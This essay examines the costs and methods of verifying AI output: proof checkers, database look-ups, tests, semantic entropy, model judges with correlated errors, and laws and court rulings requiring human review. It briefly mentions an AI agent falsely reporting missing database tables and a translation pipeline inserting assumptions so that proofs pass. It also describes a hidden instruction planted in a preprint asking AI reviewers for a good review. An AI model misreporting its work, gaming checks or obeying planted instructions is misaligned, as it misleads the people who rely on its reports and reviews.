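Still, the model fits the silent approvals in the code-review study about as well as automation bias does. A reviewer whose load has doubled gains little from finding a colleague's bug and loses an hour looking for it. The two explanations call for different remedies. A traffic light helps a doctor who wants to find errors but doesn't know where to look, but it does much less for a reviewer who has no reason to look. That reviewer might respond better if the employer gave credit for careful reviews or allowed time for them. In Huang and colleagues' model, rewarding visible checking makes more workers check, but an office that rewards comments on code may get more comments without better reviews.

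### When output grows faster than checking

Catalini, Hui and Wu (2026), in *Some Simple Economics of AGI*, apply a similar idea to the whole economy. They argue that the cost of having AI do a task falls quickly as computing power and accumulated knowledge grow, while the cost of verifying the result falls slowly, if at all, because it depends on human time and experience. As the gap widens, AI can do more work that nobody can afford to check.

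Catalini and colleagues argue that firms will then use unchecked output because they profit from it while other people bear part of the harm. Early AI products succeeded in chat, images and short pieces of code, where a person can judge the output in seconds. Output from longer and riskier tasks can't be judged that quickly. They also expect the supply of good checkers to shrink, because people become experts by doing the routine work that AI now takes over. If so, d would fall over time. In the mammogram experiment, experienced radiologists resisted wrong advice far better than beginners did, so losing a generation of experts could mean that more errors are missed.

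Cheap production changes how many outputs need checking, but not whether a particular check is worthwhile, because the cost of producing an output isn't in the break-even formula. Suppose a team has 100 hours a week for checks that take half an hour each, enough to check 200 outputs. If AI raises weekly production from 200 outputs to 2,000, the team can check only one in ten, even if every output is still risky enough to justify a check.

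The code-review study supports this part of the theory, because output grew about twice as fast as the number of reviewers. It gives less support to the prediction that hidden damage will build up, although its measures could easily have missed such damage.

The most doubtful assumption is that checking must always take a lot of human effort. *The Novelty Bottleneck* (Liang, 2026) states it precisely by treating a task as many small decisions, of which a person must inspect at least a fixed fraction. Under this assumption, a better model reduces the effort per decision, but doubling the work still doubles the checking. In Liang's simulations, a more capable AI reduced total human effort from 0.84 to 0.36 units per decision on tasks of the same novelty, but effort still grew in proportion to the size of the task.

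As Liang says, the proportion follows almost directly from the assumptions. If automatic tests can confirm that a program works, nobody needs to inspect a fixed share of its lines. A manager may also care less about the shape of the curve than about the fall from 0.84 to 0.36, which would free more than half of the staff's time.

The paper's own formula allows a bigger fall in the frequency of checks than Liang suggests. It assumes that a person checks the work before the chance that every step since the last check was right drops below 80%. If each step is 99% reliable, the person must check every 22 steps, or about 45 times in a task of 1,000 steps. At 99.9%, one check every 223 steps is enough, or four or five in the whole task. Here a tenfold cut in the error rate makes checks about ten times less frequent, whereas Liang writes that their frequency falls only "logarithmically with capability".

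Changing what the checker receives can also reduce the work of checking. *Epistemic Infrastructures of Science in AI Era Should Rebalance Costs* (Ma, 2026) proposes this for scientific papers. The work of writing a plausible paper used to keep out many bad ones. AI has removed most of that work, but a reviewer still has to identify the paper's claims, find the evidence for each and work out what the author has assumed. Every later reader who wants to verify the paper must do the same.

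Ma suggests that authors also supply a "blueprint", a map that links each claim to its evidence and assumptions, so that a reviewer can test one link at a time. If a blueprint took an author six hours and saved half an hour for everyone who checked the paper, it would save time overall once more than 12 people had used it. That would make it worthwhile for a widely read result, but not for a paper that only three reviewers will examine closely. Ma has built a prototype but has not shown how much time it saves. A careless author could also ask a model to produce the blueprint, and the reviewer would then have to check whether its links were real.

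## Checking by software and by other models

Software can check every output, including those that people have no time to review. But to replace human checkers, it would also have to catch nearly all the errors that matter without flagging too many correct statements.

Checkers are most reliable when they test something narrow. A program can confirm with near certainty that a proof is valid or that a database contains a certain paper. A model that checks any kind of text covers far more but makes more mistakes. The table lists the most reliable checkers first.

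| Checker | What a pass means | Errors it cannot see |
|---|---|---|
| Formal proof checker | The proof follows from its assumptions | A formal statement that differs from the intended one |
| Database look-up | An item with this name exists | A real item that doesn't support the claim |
| Software tests | The program worked on the cases tried | Faults in cases nobody tried |
| Comparison with a cited source | The source seems to support the claim | Errors in the source |
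| Agreement between repeated answers | The model answers consistently | Mistakes the model makes every time |
| Second model as judge | Another model found no fault | Mistakes that both models make |

### Machine-checked proofs

Lean is a programming language in which mathematicians write theorems and proofs as code. A small program called the kernel checks that each step follows from the axioms, definitions and earlier steps. It almost never accepts an invalid proof, and fluent writing doesn't affect the result. It does reject correct arguments that skip a step, but these false alarms are harmless because someone can fill in the missing step.

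The weak point is the translation from ordinary language into Lean. *The Faithfulness Gap* (2026) gives three Lean versions of the theorem "Every continuous function on a compact set attains its maximum." (A compact set of numbers is closed and bounded, like all the numbers from 0 to 1.) The faithful version adds a condition, unstated in the English, that the set is not empty. Another version omits this condition and is false, because a function on an empty set has no maximum. The last version is trivially true because it requires only that, for each point in the set, there is a point where the function is at least as large, and that can be the same point.

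Nobody could prove the false version, so the kernel would expose it. But it would accept a one-line proof of the trivial version, and a user who didn't read the Lean statement would think the real theorem had a proof.

*Beyond Compilation* (2026) measured how often such mismatches occur. A model with access to Lean wrote formal statements, and 87.2% of them compiled, meaning Lean accepted them as well formed. Only 57.7% both compiled and scored at least 9 out of 10 for faithfulness from each of two judging models. Lean's feedback accounted for most of the improvement in compiling, but nearly half of the extra statements that compiled failed the faithfulness test. A model that can retry until the software accepts its work may still produce statements that don't match what users meant.

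Human experts found far fewer mismatches in a newer system. *Paper2Lean* (Bai, Li and colleagues, 2026) used agents built on GPT-5.6-Terra to translate 20 papers on mathematical optimisation into Lean. All 20 translations compiled with complete proofs. Four experts then compared the formal statements with the papers and judged 473 of 494 faithful. That leaves 21 unfaithful statements, although the results for individual papers add up to 24. The rate is between 4% and 5% either way.

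The system had an agent for checking meaning, but a later stage could add assumptions if a proof kept failing. In one case, these included key facts that the proof was supposed to derive. The errors were also clustered, with none in thirteen papers but 6 in the 24 statements from another.

The corrected translations contain 110,910 lines of code for about 400 pages of papers, but a reader can leave the proofs to Lean's kernel and compare only the statements and definitions with the original. Software can help with that comparison by searching for counterexamples, but *Faults in Our Formal Benchmarking* (2026) reports that finding many of the defects in formal statements still requires understanding what the statements mean.

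### OpenAI's 722 manuscripts

On 6 October 2026, OpenAI published 722 mathematical manuscripts from an unreleased model. Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Publishes 722 AI-Generated Math Manuscripts From An Unreleased Model* reports that OpenAI had given the model roughly 4,000 problems and sorted the manuscripts into 372 families of related results. OpenAI's announcement, *Sharing AI progress in mathematics*, said that many of the proofs came with Lean versions. Infobae's *OpenAI publica 700 trabajos matemáticos de IA entre errores y cuestionamientos* (2026) reports that about 42% of the main results had a Lean version. OpenAI warned that some of the results without one could contain errors.

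OpenAI withdrew three manuscripts because of a sign error a day after releasing 722, according to Retraction Watch's *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts* (2026). The error invalidated an argument in one manuscript and a construction that the other two relied on. Lean catches this kind of mistake because a step that depends on the wrong sign doesn't follow from the one before.

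OpenAI also revised 14 other manuscripts. With the three withdrawals, that makes 17, or 2.4% of the total. This isn't an error rate, since mathematicians had barely begun to read the rest. Andrew Sutherland of MIT expects most of the results to be correct or fixable, but he also expects some errors, possibly serious ones. He is concerned about the proofs that have no Lean version.

If each family has one main result, the proofs of about 216 main results lack a Lean version. A specialist who needed two weeks to check each proof by hand would take more than eight years to check them all, while the model used the equivalent of about three hours of ChatGPT Pro computing for an average result. OpenAI had already acknowledged in *Our First Proof submissions* (2026), about an earlier set of ten research problems, that such proofs are hard to verify without expert review.

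Alex Townsend, a mathematician at Cornell, thinks OpenAI should have announced the verified manuscripts first, according to Infobae's *Un error obliga a OpenAI a retirar tres estudios matemáticos* (2026). That would have let people rely on some of the results while they checked the others. But a Lean proof doesn't show that a result is interesting. Kevin Buzzard of Imperial College London looked at 30 manuscripts in his field and found only seven relevant.

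### Database look-ups

A look-up checks whether a case, paper or package appears in a database. It is fast and uses few resources, so a court or journal could run one on every citation it receives. It catches nearly every invented name if the database is complete.

A database look-up raises false alarms when the database has gaps or spellings differ. Retraction Watch's *‘Give this paper a good review’* reports that Maxim Topaz and colleagues audited nearly 2.5 million biomedical papers. About one in 277 papers from the first seven weeks of 2026 cited a paper that didn't exist, up from one in 458 in 2025. The researchers used AI to separate fabricated references from real ones that had, for example, abbreviated titles, so their figures depend on both the look-up and a model's judgement.

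A match can also give false reassurance. If an attacker registers an invented package name, it will pass the look-up. A search by title alone would pass a real article listed under the wrong authors. Most importantly, a real citation may not support the claim it accompanies. In HalluHard, this was the main fault that remained after models gained web search.

Users can also misread what a database records. An OpenAI manager announced that GPT-5 had solved ten mathematical problems a website listed as "open". The site's owner, Thomas Bloom, replied that "open" meant only that he didn't know of a solution. According to The Decoder's *Leading OpenAI researcher announced a GPT-5 math breakthrough that never happened*, GPT-5 had found existing research that Bloom had missed.

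### Software tests

A software test runs a program on a chosen input and compares the result with the expected one. A failure shows that something is wrong with the program or the test, but a pass shows only that the program gave the expected result for that input. For example, a program that treats every fourth year as a leap year gives the right number of days in February for 2023, 2024 and 2028, but the wrong number for 2100, which is not a leap year.

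In 2023, Jiawei Liu and colleagues added about 80 times as many tests to a popular set of programming problems. The share of model-written programs that passed fell by up to 29%. Today's models write better programs, but a faulty program could still pass the original tests just as easily.

Tests can catch false reports as well as faulty code. In the session described earlier, a test that started the server would have exposed the agent's false claim about the missing database tables before the user did. But if the agent writes the test too, it may build the same misunderstanding into the code and the test. Tests can also reject a correct program because it formats its answer in an unexpected way.

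### Comparing claims with their sources

A program can check whether a citation supports a claim by retrieving the source and having a model compare the two. HalluHard's judging program works this way and agreed with human labels on 87.9% of decisions.

An agreement rate doesn't show how many errors such a checker misses. Suppose 300 of 1,000 claims are unsupported and the program's labels differ from the correct human labels on 121. If all 121 are missed errors, the program catches only 60% of the unsupported claims. If all are false alarms, it catches every unsupported claim but wrongly flags 17% of the supported ones. An office needs both the miss rate and the false alarm rate to decide whether to rely on the program.

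This check also treats the source as true, so it will pass a wrong date that a model copied faithfully from a newspaper.

### Repeated answers and semantic entropy

When no source is available, software can ask the model the same question several times. If the answers conflict, at least one is wrong, unless the question has several right answers.

Semantic entropy measures this disagreement by meaning instead of wording. Suppose a model says ten times where someone was born. Another program groups answers that mean the same thing, such as "Lyon" and "in Lyon, France". If pᵢ is the share of answers in group i, the entropy is

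−Σ pᵢ ln pᵢ.

The entropy is 0 if all ten answers agree and 2.3 if all ten differ. If seven answers are Lyon, two are Paris and one is Nice, it is 0.8. An office could, for example, send a person every answer with an entropy above 0.5. A lower cut-off would catch more errors but also flag more correct answers.

Sebastian Farquhar and colleagues tested semantic entropy in a 2024 *Nature* paper. Given one right and one wrong answer picked at random, it ranked the wrong one as more uncertain about 79% of the time, averaged over 30 combinations of models and tasks. A measure that ignored meaning did so about 69% of the time, and guessing would do so 50% of the time. The models they used are now old, so the figures may not hold for current ones.

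The method can't detect an error that a model repeats consistently, as the models sometimes did in the two-answer experiment in *Nature*.

### A second model as judge

A model can also judge another model's work directly. For *MonperrusBench* (2026), the software researcher Martin Monperrus asked 29 models for his biography and marked the false statements himself. He then gave five models a list of these statements and asked which ones appeared in each biography. The table gives results for four of these judges.

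| Judge | Known errors found | Flags that were right |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 88% | 99% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 92% | 72% |
| GPT-5.2 | 88% | 65% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 34% | 25% |

Claude found slightly more errors than Gemini, but more than a quarter of Claude's flags were false alarms. Even the best judges missed about one in ten known errors, although they were given the list.

Gemini's own biography of Monperrus contained four errors, so its success as a judge depended heavily on the list, which a person had to make. As Monperrus acknowledges, a judge using such a list can't detect an error that isn't on it.

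The text can also contain instructions to the judge. Retraction Watch describes a preprint with a hidden request for a good review, in tiny letters that matched the colour of a graph. A human reader would probably miss the request, but a model could read and follow it. The publisher later retracted the paper.

### Reviewing 67 statements instead of 1,000

An imperfect checker can still save a person a lot of work. Suppose a model makes 1,000 statements, 20 of which are false, and the checker catches 90% of the false statements and wrongly flags 5% of the true ones.

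| | False statements | True statements | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 18 | 49 | 67 |
| Not flagged | 2 | 931 | 933 |
| Total | 20 | 980 | 1,000 |

A person now reviews 67 statements instead of 1,000. If the person judges all 67 correctly, 2 false statements remain.

Of the flagged statements, 27% are false, compared with 2% of the full set. The rest are false alarms, which are common because true statements far outnumber false ones. If people miss more errors when errors are rare, reviewing only flagged statements should help them stay alert.

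Suppose the reviewer catches 80% of the false statements they see. Each human check costs $20, and each automated check costs 20 cents. The last two rows of the table add the cost of checking to the losses from the remaining errors.

| | Person reviews all 1,000 | Person reviews the 67 flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Cost of checking | $20,000 | $1,540 |
| Errors remaining | 4 | 5.6 |
| Total cost at $5,000 per error | $40,000 | $29,540 |
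| Total cost at $100,000 per error | $420,000 | $561,540 |

Selective checking leaves 1.6 more errors but costs $18,460 less, so it is the better choice unless an uncaught error costs more than about $11,500.

Selective checking can also remain worthwhile when full checking costs more than it saves. If a better model makes 2 false statements in 1,000, full checking costs $12,500 for each error caught. The automated checker would flag about 52 of those statements, and selective checking would cost about $860 for each error caught. If each missed error costs an office $5,000, the office would save money by reviewing only the flagged statements.

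### When models make the same mistakes

The example assumes that the checker catches 90% of the model's errors, but a checker that makes the same mistakes as the model may catch far fewer. In Monperrus's test, Google's Gemini 3 Pro and Alibaba's Qwen3-32B both gave 2007 as the year of his doctorate, but the correct year was 2008. Someone who used either model to check the other could take their agreement as confirmation.

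*Agreement Overstates Evidence* (Hossain, Yousefi and Lim, 2026) measured how often model judges share errors. The judges had to choose the better of two responses, which is a broader task than finding hallucinations. GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 averaged 92% accuracy on 400 pairs from the RewardBench benchmark. If their errors were independent, a majority vote would be wrong about 2% of the time. It was wrong 6.7% of the time, only slightly better than the 8% average for a single judge.

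Hossain and colleagues estimate how many independent judges would provide the same amount of information as a panel of n judges:

n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ).

Here ρ is the average correlation between the judges' errors. It is 0 if their errors are unrelated and 1 if they always err together. For the three leading models it was 0.56, so they were equivalent to about 1.4 independent judges. A panel of ten judges, made from five small open-weight models each given two kinds of instructions, was equivalent to about 3.5.

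Using models from different companies may not solve the problem of shared errors. The average correlation between leading models' errors was 0.42 across companies and 0.40 within Google's Gemini family. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) had found that models from the same developer made more similar errors, but also that more accurate models shared more of their errors.

Using a different kind of judge may not help either. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) compared language models with decision models, which are cheaper and faster. The two kinds made errors on many of the same cases, so passing cases from one to the other helped little. Some of these apparent errors may come from disagreement among the human raters or from conventions not explained to the judges.

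Mixing strong and weak models makes a panel's judgments more independent but not always more accurate. Hossain and colleagues combined six leading models with five small ones, and the panel was equivalent to 3.8 independent judges. Its majority vote was right on 91.5% of the RewardBench pairs, compared with 93.3% for GPT, Claude and Grok alone. On a set of safety questions, the mixed panel scored higher, 71.3% to 68.0%.

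A more promising remedy is to give the checker evidence that the first model didn't supply. A package registry or a signed contract, for example, doesn't depend on what either model learned in training. The sources also need to be independent of each other, because ten websites that copied the same mistake count as one source.

### Who checks the checker?

An office can't learn how many errors its checker misses from the flagged statements alone. Suppose the checker in the earlier example actually catches 50% of false statements instead of 90%. It flags 59 statements and lets 10 false ones through. The reviewer sees 10 errors instead of 18 and might conclude that the model has improved.

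Random human audits of unflagged statements can help show whether the checker catches 50% of errors or 90%. Auditing 5% of these statements adds about 47 to the human review of each batch of 1,000, bringing the total to a little over 100. After 20 batches, a careful auditor should have found about 10 errors if the checker catches 50%, but only about 2 if it catches 90%.

Hossain and colleagues recommend using a small set of examples with trusted answers, which can reveal mistakes the models share before an office relies on the checker. In one part of their study, they used 100 human-labelled examples to choose how to combine the judges' votes. The office would need to test the checker again after changing either model, because a new model may make errors that the old examples don't cover.

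A fixed rate of false acceptances can also become a bigger problem as valid results become rarer. In *NOVA*, Avestimehr, Duffy and Médard (2026) study systems that generate possible discoveries, keep those that pass a check and learn from them. For example, a checker might accept every valid result and 1% of invalid ones. From a batch of 200 new valid results and 800 invalid ones, the system would keep 200 valid results and 8 invalid ones. Once the easy discoveries have run out, a batch might contain 5 new valid results, 900 invalid ones and 95 repeats. The system would then keep 5 new valid results and 9 invalid ones, although the checker is as accurate as before. So the rate of false acceptances that such a system can tolerate falls as new valid results become rarer. In their model, human experts can help by getting more of the valid results accepted and by adding results of their own.

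### Omissions, judgement and unrecorded facts

A program that checks every sentence in a summary won't detect important facts that the summary leaves out. Software can catch some of these omissions by listing the facts in the source and looking for each one in the summary. But every summary leaves out most of its source, so the software would have to recognise that a patient's transplant assessment matters and that the colour of the waiting room doesn't.

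Tasks that require judgement have a similar difficulty. A program can confirm that a contract allows 30 days to pay, but whether those terms are acceptable depends on the client's finances and plans. The client could write some of their preferences as rules for a model to apply, but someone would still have to choose the rules and notice when a case doesn't fit them.

Some facts aren't in any record that software can consult. If an AI scribe writes that a patient's pain began on Tuesday, an audio recording of the consultation can show whether the patient said so, but not whether the patient was right or which knee they were pointing to. The doctor or a chatbot could ask the patient, but either way the check depends on a person who knows the answer.

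## Who must check: professional duties and law

Some people must check AI output even when checking costs more than the errors it prevents. Lawyers must verify the cases they cite in court, and from July 2027 employers in California will need a person to corroborate any dismissal based mainly on software. The break-even rate doesn't determine whether these people must check, because judges and legislators wrote some of the rules for reasons other than the number of errors. Some rules require a person to check particular outputs, while others let the company choose how to check and hold it responsible for the harm.

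### The lawyer who signs

The leading English ruling, the High Court of Justice's *Frederick Ayinde v The London Borough of Haringey* (2025), dealt with two cases in which lawyers had cited invented authorities to a court. In one, a trainee barrister cited five nonexistent cases in a homeless man's claim against a London council. A judge ordered her and the law centre that had instructed her to pay £2,000 each. In the other, a man suing a bank for £89.4 million researched the law himself, partly with AI tools, and his solicitor relied on the results without checking them. Of the 45 citations that reached the court, 18 were to cases that did not exist, including one attributed to the judge dealing with the application.

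The court held that lawyers who use AI for legal research must check the results against authoritative sources, such as the National Archives' database of judgments, before they advise a client or address a court. The duty also covers lawyers who rely on someone else's AI research. The judges compared this duty to a lawyer's responsibility for a trainee's work. They did not let the solicitor blame his client.

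The duty falls on the person who presents the document. The judge who fined the barrister wrote that she was responsible for the document "because she puts her name on it". The barrister denied using AI, and the judge made the order without deciding whether she had.

The High Court of Justice also reasoned that freely available chatbots can't do reliable legal research. Tools that make fewer errors would weaken that reason but not the one based on the signature.

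American rules similarly hold lawyers responsible for what they sign. Under Rule 11 of the Federal Rules of Civil Procedure, a lawyer who signs a filing certifies, after a reasonable inquiry, that its claims rest on existing law or a serious argument for changing it. The American Bar Association's Formal Opinion 512, from July 2024, explains how lawyers' existing duties apply to generative AI. The opinion is advisory because each state sets its own binding rules.

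A professional duty to check AI output can sometimes be met by checking only part of it. Under Opinion 512, how much a lawyer must check depends on the tool and the task. Lawyers must review citations before filing them. But a lawyer who uses AI to summarise a large set of contracts need not read every contract if they have already tested the tool on a smaller set and found its summaries accurate.

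The opinion doesn't specify how many contracts the lawyer should test. A lawyer who finds no errors in 30 summaries can be 95% confident only that the error rate is below about 10%. To be equally confident that it is below 0.5%, the lawyer would need about 600 error-free summaries, as calculated earlier.

Newer rules keep the lawyer responsible. Engadget's *California's new law bans companies from relying on AI to fire workers* reports that the laws California enacted in September 2026 also prohibit lawyers from "fully handing over core legal work", such as drafting briefs, to AI. In England, the Civil Justice Council, which advises on court procedure, proposed in February 2026 that lawyers who take responsibility for a legal argument by name should not have to declare that they used AI. But it proposed that witness statements prepared for trial should include a declaration that AI had not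 generated the content. A witness statement is supposed to contain the witness's own account, so one written by AI would be objectionable even if every sentence were true.

English judges can strike out a lawyer's case, refer the lawyer to a regulator or start proceedings for contempt, which carries up to two years in prison. In the United States, a court in California ordered two law firms to pay about $31,000 in 2025 over a brief with invented citations. A federal court in Oregon imposed one of the largest penalties so far, about $110,000 in fines and legal fees, in a family dispute over a winery.

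At the median US penalty of $3,000, the $200 citation check described earlier breaks even if 8% of briefs have a material error. At a penalty of $110,000, it breaks even at about 0.23%, or one brief in 440. A lawyer can't know in advance which penalty a court will choose, so the risk of a larger one makes checking worthwhile even at error rates too low to justify it at the median.

### Human oversight under the EU's AI Act

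Article 14 of the European Union's AI Act requires suppliers of systems that the Act classifies as high-risk to design them so that people can oversee them effectively while they are in use. Those people must be able to understand the system's limits, notice malfunctions, stay aware of automation bias, interpret the output correctly, override it and stop the system. Under Article 26, the organisation that uses the system must assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority.

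An organisation could meet these requirements without having a person check every output, because the oversight only has to suit the system's risks, autonomy and setting. The Act is stricter about remote biometric identification, such as matching a face in a crowd to a database. Nobody may act on a match until at least two qualified people have separately confirmed it, although the law can exempt police and border authorities where this would be disproportionate. If each person catches 80% of false matches and they err independently, together they miss 4% instead of the 20% that one person would miss, but the gain is smaller if the same lookalike fools both.

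The high-risk category has two parts. The first covers AI in products that already need an outside safety assessment, such as lifts and many medical devices, if the AI is a safety component or the product itself. The second lists uses in fields such as hiring, education, credit scoring, policing and the courts. The courts entry covers systems that help judges research and interpret the law, not those that help lawyers write briefs. A chatbot that drafts memos or summarises meetings would normally fall outside both parts, so Article 14 will not cover most everyday hallucinations.

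EU legislators have postponed the high-risk duties. Those for the listed uses now apply from 2 December 2027 instead of August 2026, and those for products from 2 August 2028 instead of August 2027. Until regulators begin to enforce Article 14, companies can't be sure what will count as effective oversight.

Article 50, on transparency, gives publishers a separate reason to use human reviewers. Anyone who publishes AI-generated text to inform the public about matters of public interest must disclose that AI produced it, unless the text has gone through human review or editorial control and someone holds editorial responsibility for it. The article doesn't specify how thorough the review must be, so a publisher might be tempted to have an editor skim the text to avoid the disclosure.

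### Dismissal by software in California

California's rule is narrower than Article 14 but stricter about what a person must do. It prohibits employers from relying solely on an automated decision system to discipline or fire someone (CalMatters, *SB 947*, 2026). If the employer relies primarily on one, a person must corroborate the decision, for example with personnel files or witness interviews. The employer may not use the system's output if the person can't corroborate the decision or finds the output inaccurate, incomplete or misleading. The law takes effect on 1 July 2027.

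This law defines an automated decision system as software whose scores, classifications or recommendations assist or replace human judgement. Many of these systems are not language models, and the errors it is meant to prevent are often not hallucinations. National Law Review's *California Enacts Two New AI in Employment Bills* gives the example of a program that reads timecards and identifies an employee as chronically absent, after which a reviewer finds from the employee's file that they were on protected leave. The program may have counted every absence correctly, but it lacked the information about leave that made the dismissal wrong.

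Supporters gave several reasons for requiring a person. *SB 947* (2026), an analysis by California's Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection, lists biased training data, inferences that nobody can explain, and systems that fail to account for the complexity of human behaviour. Better software might address some of these concerns. Lorena Gonzalez, president of the state's labour federation, made a different case, asking the governor to protect "the dignity of work" in a statement included in *Legislature Approves No Robo Bosses Act of 2026* (2026), published by the Office of Sen. Jerry McNerney. If employees are owed a decision by a person, as a defendant is owed a judge, a lower error rate doesn't remove the obligation.

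The final law requires a weaker check than an earlier version of the bill did. The earlier version, described in the committee's June 2026 analysis, required a human reviewer to conduct an independent investigation. Under the version that passed, the reviewer may corroborate the decision using the same data the system used. If a faulty time clock recorded absences that never happened, the manager would confirm the program's decision using the same false record that produced it.

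National Law Review's *The Robots Are Here! California Enacts AI Restrictions For the Workplace* says the law is also narrower than a bill the governor vetoed in 2025, which would have covered hiring, promotion and independent contractors. Employees can't sue under the new law. The state labour commissioner and public prosecutors enforce it, with a civil penalty of $500 per violation. If one violation in ten led to a penalty, skipping the review would cost an employer $50 on average, perhaps less than the manager's time is worth. Prosecutors can also seek punitive damages and legal fees, which could make the risk much larger.

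### Google's liability for its own summaries

Companies that offer AI answers often warn users to check them. In 2026, a Munich court decided that such a warning does not free the company from liability. *Landgericht* (dpa-AFX, 2026) reports that Google can be directly liable for its AI's false answers.

According to GameStar's *»Nutzer sollen selbst prüfen« reicht nicht*, the court issued an interim injunction on 28 May at the request of two Munich publishers. Google's AI Overviews, the summaries that appear with its search results, had contained accusations that the publishers lured customers into subscription traps and charged for services they never provided. The court found that the AI had mixed up information and that some of the accusations did not appear in the sources Google cited, which makes those accusations unfaithful as well as false.

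Google argued that people know AI makes mistakes and can check the linked sources themselves. The court rejected this and treated the summaries as Google's own statements. Dr. Web's *Haftet Google bald für seine KI-Antworten?* adds that the judges thought labelling the text as AI-generated made no difference. *Google KI-Suche* points out that the decision is provisional, but Stanciuc (2026) suggests in *Google is liable for its AI Overviews, German court rules* that it could affect every AI answer engine if it holds.

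In the break-even formula, the ruling moves part of L, the loss from an uncaught error, from the publishers to Google. This liability gives Google a reason to prevent harmful errors and leaves it to find the cheapest way. The ruling doesn't require Google to have people read the summaries, which would be impossible with billions of searches a day. Google could instead have software confirm that a cited source contains each accusation, or decline to write a summary when someone searches for a company's name and the word "scam".

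A Canadian tribunal reached a similar result in 2024, after Air Canada's chatbot misinformed a passenger about discounted fares for bereaved relatives. The airline had to compensate him, even though he could have found the correct policy elsewhere on its website. The tribunal readily held the airline responsible, although no employee had approved the chatbot's reply.

### Medical tasks without a routine reviewer

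In a few medical tasks, regulators let AI output take effect without a clinician reviewing it first.

| System | What it does alone | What it leaves to people |
|---|---|---|
| IDx-DR, eye screening (United States, 2018) | Decides whether an adult with diabetes should see an eye specialist or have another screening in a year | Other eye diseases, treatment and patients whose photographs are unusable |
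| ChestLink, chest X-rays (European Union, 2022) | Reports on X-rays that it is highly confident are normal | All other X-rays |
| Doctronic, prescription renewals (Utah, 2026) | Renews about 190 common drugs that a clinician has already prescribed | New prescriptions, pain and ADHD drugs, injections and uncertain cases |

Before the US Food and Drug Administration authorised IDx-DR, its maker tested it on 900 people with diabetes at ten primary care sites. Specialists graded the patients' eyes separately. The device detected 87.4% of patients who had more than mild damage to the retina and correctly cleared 89.5% of those without it.

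Suppose 1,000 patients use the device and 100 have the disease. It refers about 87 of them to a specialist, along with about 95 healthy patients. The other 818, including about 13 who have the disease, get instructions to return in a year. Specialists see about 182 patients instead of 1,000, but the device misses about one in eight people who have the disease.

The FDA accepted this error rate for a device with no reviewer. About half of people with diabetes do not see an eye doctor every year, so for many patients the alternative to the device was no examination. The disease also usually develops slowly, so another test a year later may catch what the first one missed. This keeps L lower than it would be for a missed heart attack, for example.

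The maker has accepted liability for the device's errors and carries insurance for them. In 2019, the American Medical Association called on developers of autonomous AI to do this, since a doctor who can't review a diagnosis has little control over its accuracy.

ChestLink applies selective checking to radiology. It reports on the easiest X-rays by itself and leaves radiologists every image on which its result is uncertain. A hospital first runs it on old X-rays, then uses it under supervision, and only later lets it issue reports alone.

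Neither device is a chatbot. IDx-DR takes one kind of photograph and gives one of a few fixed results, so a trial with 900 people can cover most of the cases it will be used on. No trial of that size could cover most of the uses of a model that answers any medical question in free text.

Utah's pilot is more relevant to hallucination, because Doctronic's software questions patients in ordinary language. The state relaxed its usual rules for the company under a programme for testing AI. Doctronic reported that its AI's treatment plans matched those of doctors in 99.2% of 500 urgent-care cases. The company's figure measures how often the AI agreed with doctors, which doesn't establish that the plans were correct. Urgent care also differs from renewing a prescription, where the main danger is that a patient's health or other medicines have changed since a doctor last checked.

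The state therefore also required doctors to review the first 250 renewals in each class of drugs before the software could act alone. If the doctors found no serious errors and would have caught any that occurred, Utah could be 95% confident that the serious error rate was below about 1.2%. That would rule out a very unreliable system. But 1.2% is above the 0.5% break-even rate for the earlier $5,000 task, so 250 clean renewals would not show that dropping the check saves money at those stakes.

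Doctronic also took out malpractice insurance that covers the AI, and the pilot tracks safety and other outcomes. An insurer that pays for an AI's mistakes has its own reason to ask how often they occur.

California has taken the opposite approach with a new law, AB 1979, which bars hospitals and clinics from letting AI replace a licensed professional's judgement, according to PYMNTS's *AI Can’t Fire You in California Without a Human*. Software with the same error rate may therefore need a reviewer in one state but not in another.

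### Does accountability require a person to check?

Many people believe that a person should check important AI output however reliable it becomes. Their argument has four steps:

1. When a statement or decision harms someone, somebody must be able to explain it, correct it and accept a penalty.
2. Software can't do this, because it has no licence to lose and no money to pay.
3. A person can fairly answer for an output only if they have good grounds for believing it.
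4. To have good grounds, that person must check the output before anyone relies on it.

The first three steps are convincing. A judge, a regulator and her client could all hold the trainee barrister accountable, which they could not do with a chatbot. The threat of a penalty also gives people a reason to be careful, which matters when workers would otherwise gain by skipping checks, as in the model by Huang and colleagues.

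The fourth step is the doubtful one, because a person can have good grounds for trusting an output they never checked. Doctors act on blood tests every day without repeating them. They rely on a laboratory that calibrates its machines and takes part in proficiency tests, in which an outside body checks the laboratory's results on samples whose contents that body already knows. If a machine fails, the laboratory or the manufacturer may be held responsible. The doctor is still responsible for choosing the right test and interpreting the result sensibly.

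US judges have considered a similar approach to evidence. In 2025, a committee of the federal courts published draft Rule 707, which would cover machine-generated evidence offered without an expert witness. The party offering it would have to show that the output rested on sufficient data and reliable methods, much as an expert must. The draft exempts simple scientific instruments. Under such a rule, evidence about the process would replace the testimony that a human witness normally gives.

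The comparison with instruments has limits. A blood analyser measures the same few substances every day, and its errors change little from week to week. Developers replace language models every few months, and users keep giving them new tasks, so an old test may be a poor guide to today's output. This is a strong argument against trusting a general-purpose chatbot on the basis of a test, but a much weaker one against trusting a fixed version of a model that does one narrow job, such as extracting renewal dates from leases, if the office retests it after each change.

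A requirement for human review can also make accountability worse, because a nominal reviewer can take the blame for a failure and shield the company that built or bought the system. The researcher Madeleine Clare Elish calls such a person a "moral crumple zone", after the part of a car that absorbs the force of a crash to protect the driver. Suppose a clinic asks a doctor to approve 200 AI-written prescription renewals a day, with 30 seconds for each. Every renewal carries the doctor's name, even though the doctor doesn't have time to open every patient's records.

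Ben Green studied 41 policies on human oversight of government algorithms and concluded in 2022 that people mostly can't perform the oversight these policies expect. He also argued that the policies make it easier to adopt faulty systems, because the reviewer's presence reassures everyone. The experiments on doctors and radiologists described earlier support his first point. Green proposes requiring agencies to show, before they use an algorithm, that it suits the task and that the proposed oversight works.

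Someone must be answerable for a model's outputs, but that doesn't mean a person must check every one. The case for human checking is stronger when someone is owed a person's judgement. An employee facing dismissal, for example, may want someone to hear their side and be able to change the decision, which an accurate score doesn't provide. A client who wants a list of dates from 500 leases usually cares only whether the dates are right.

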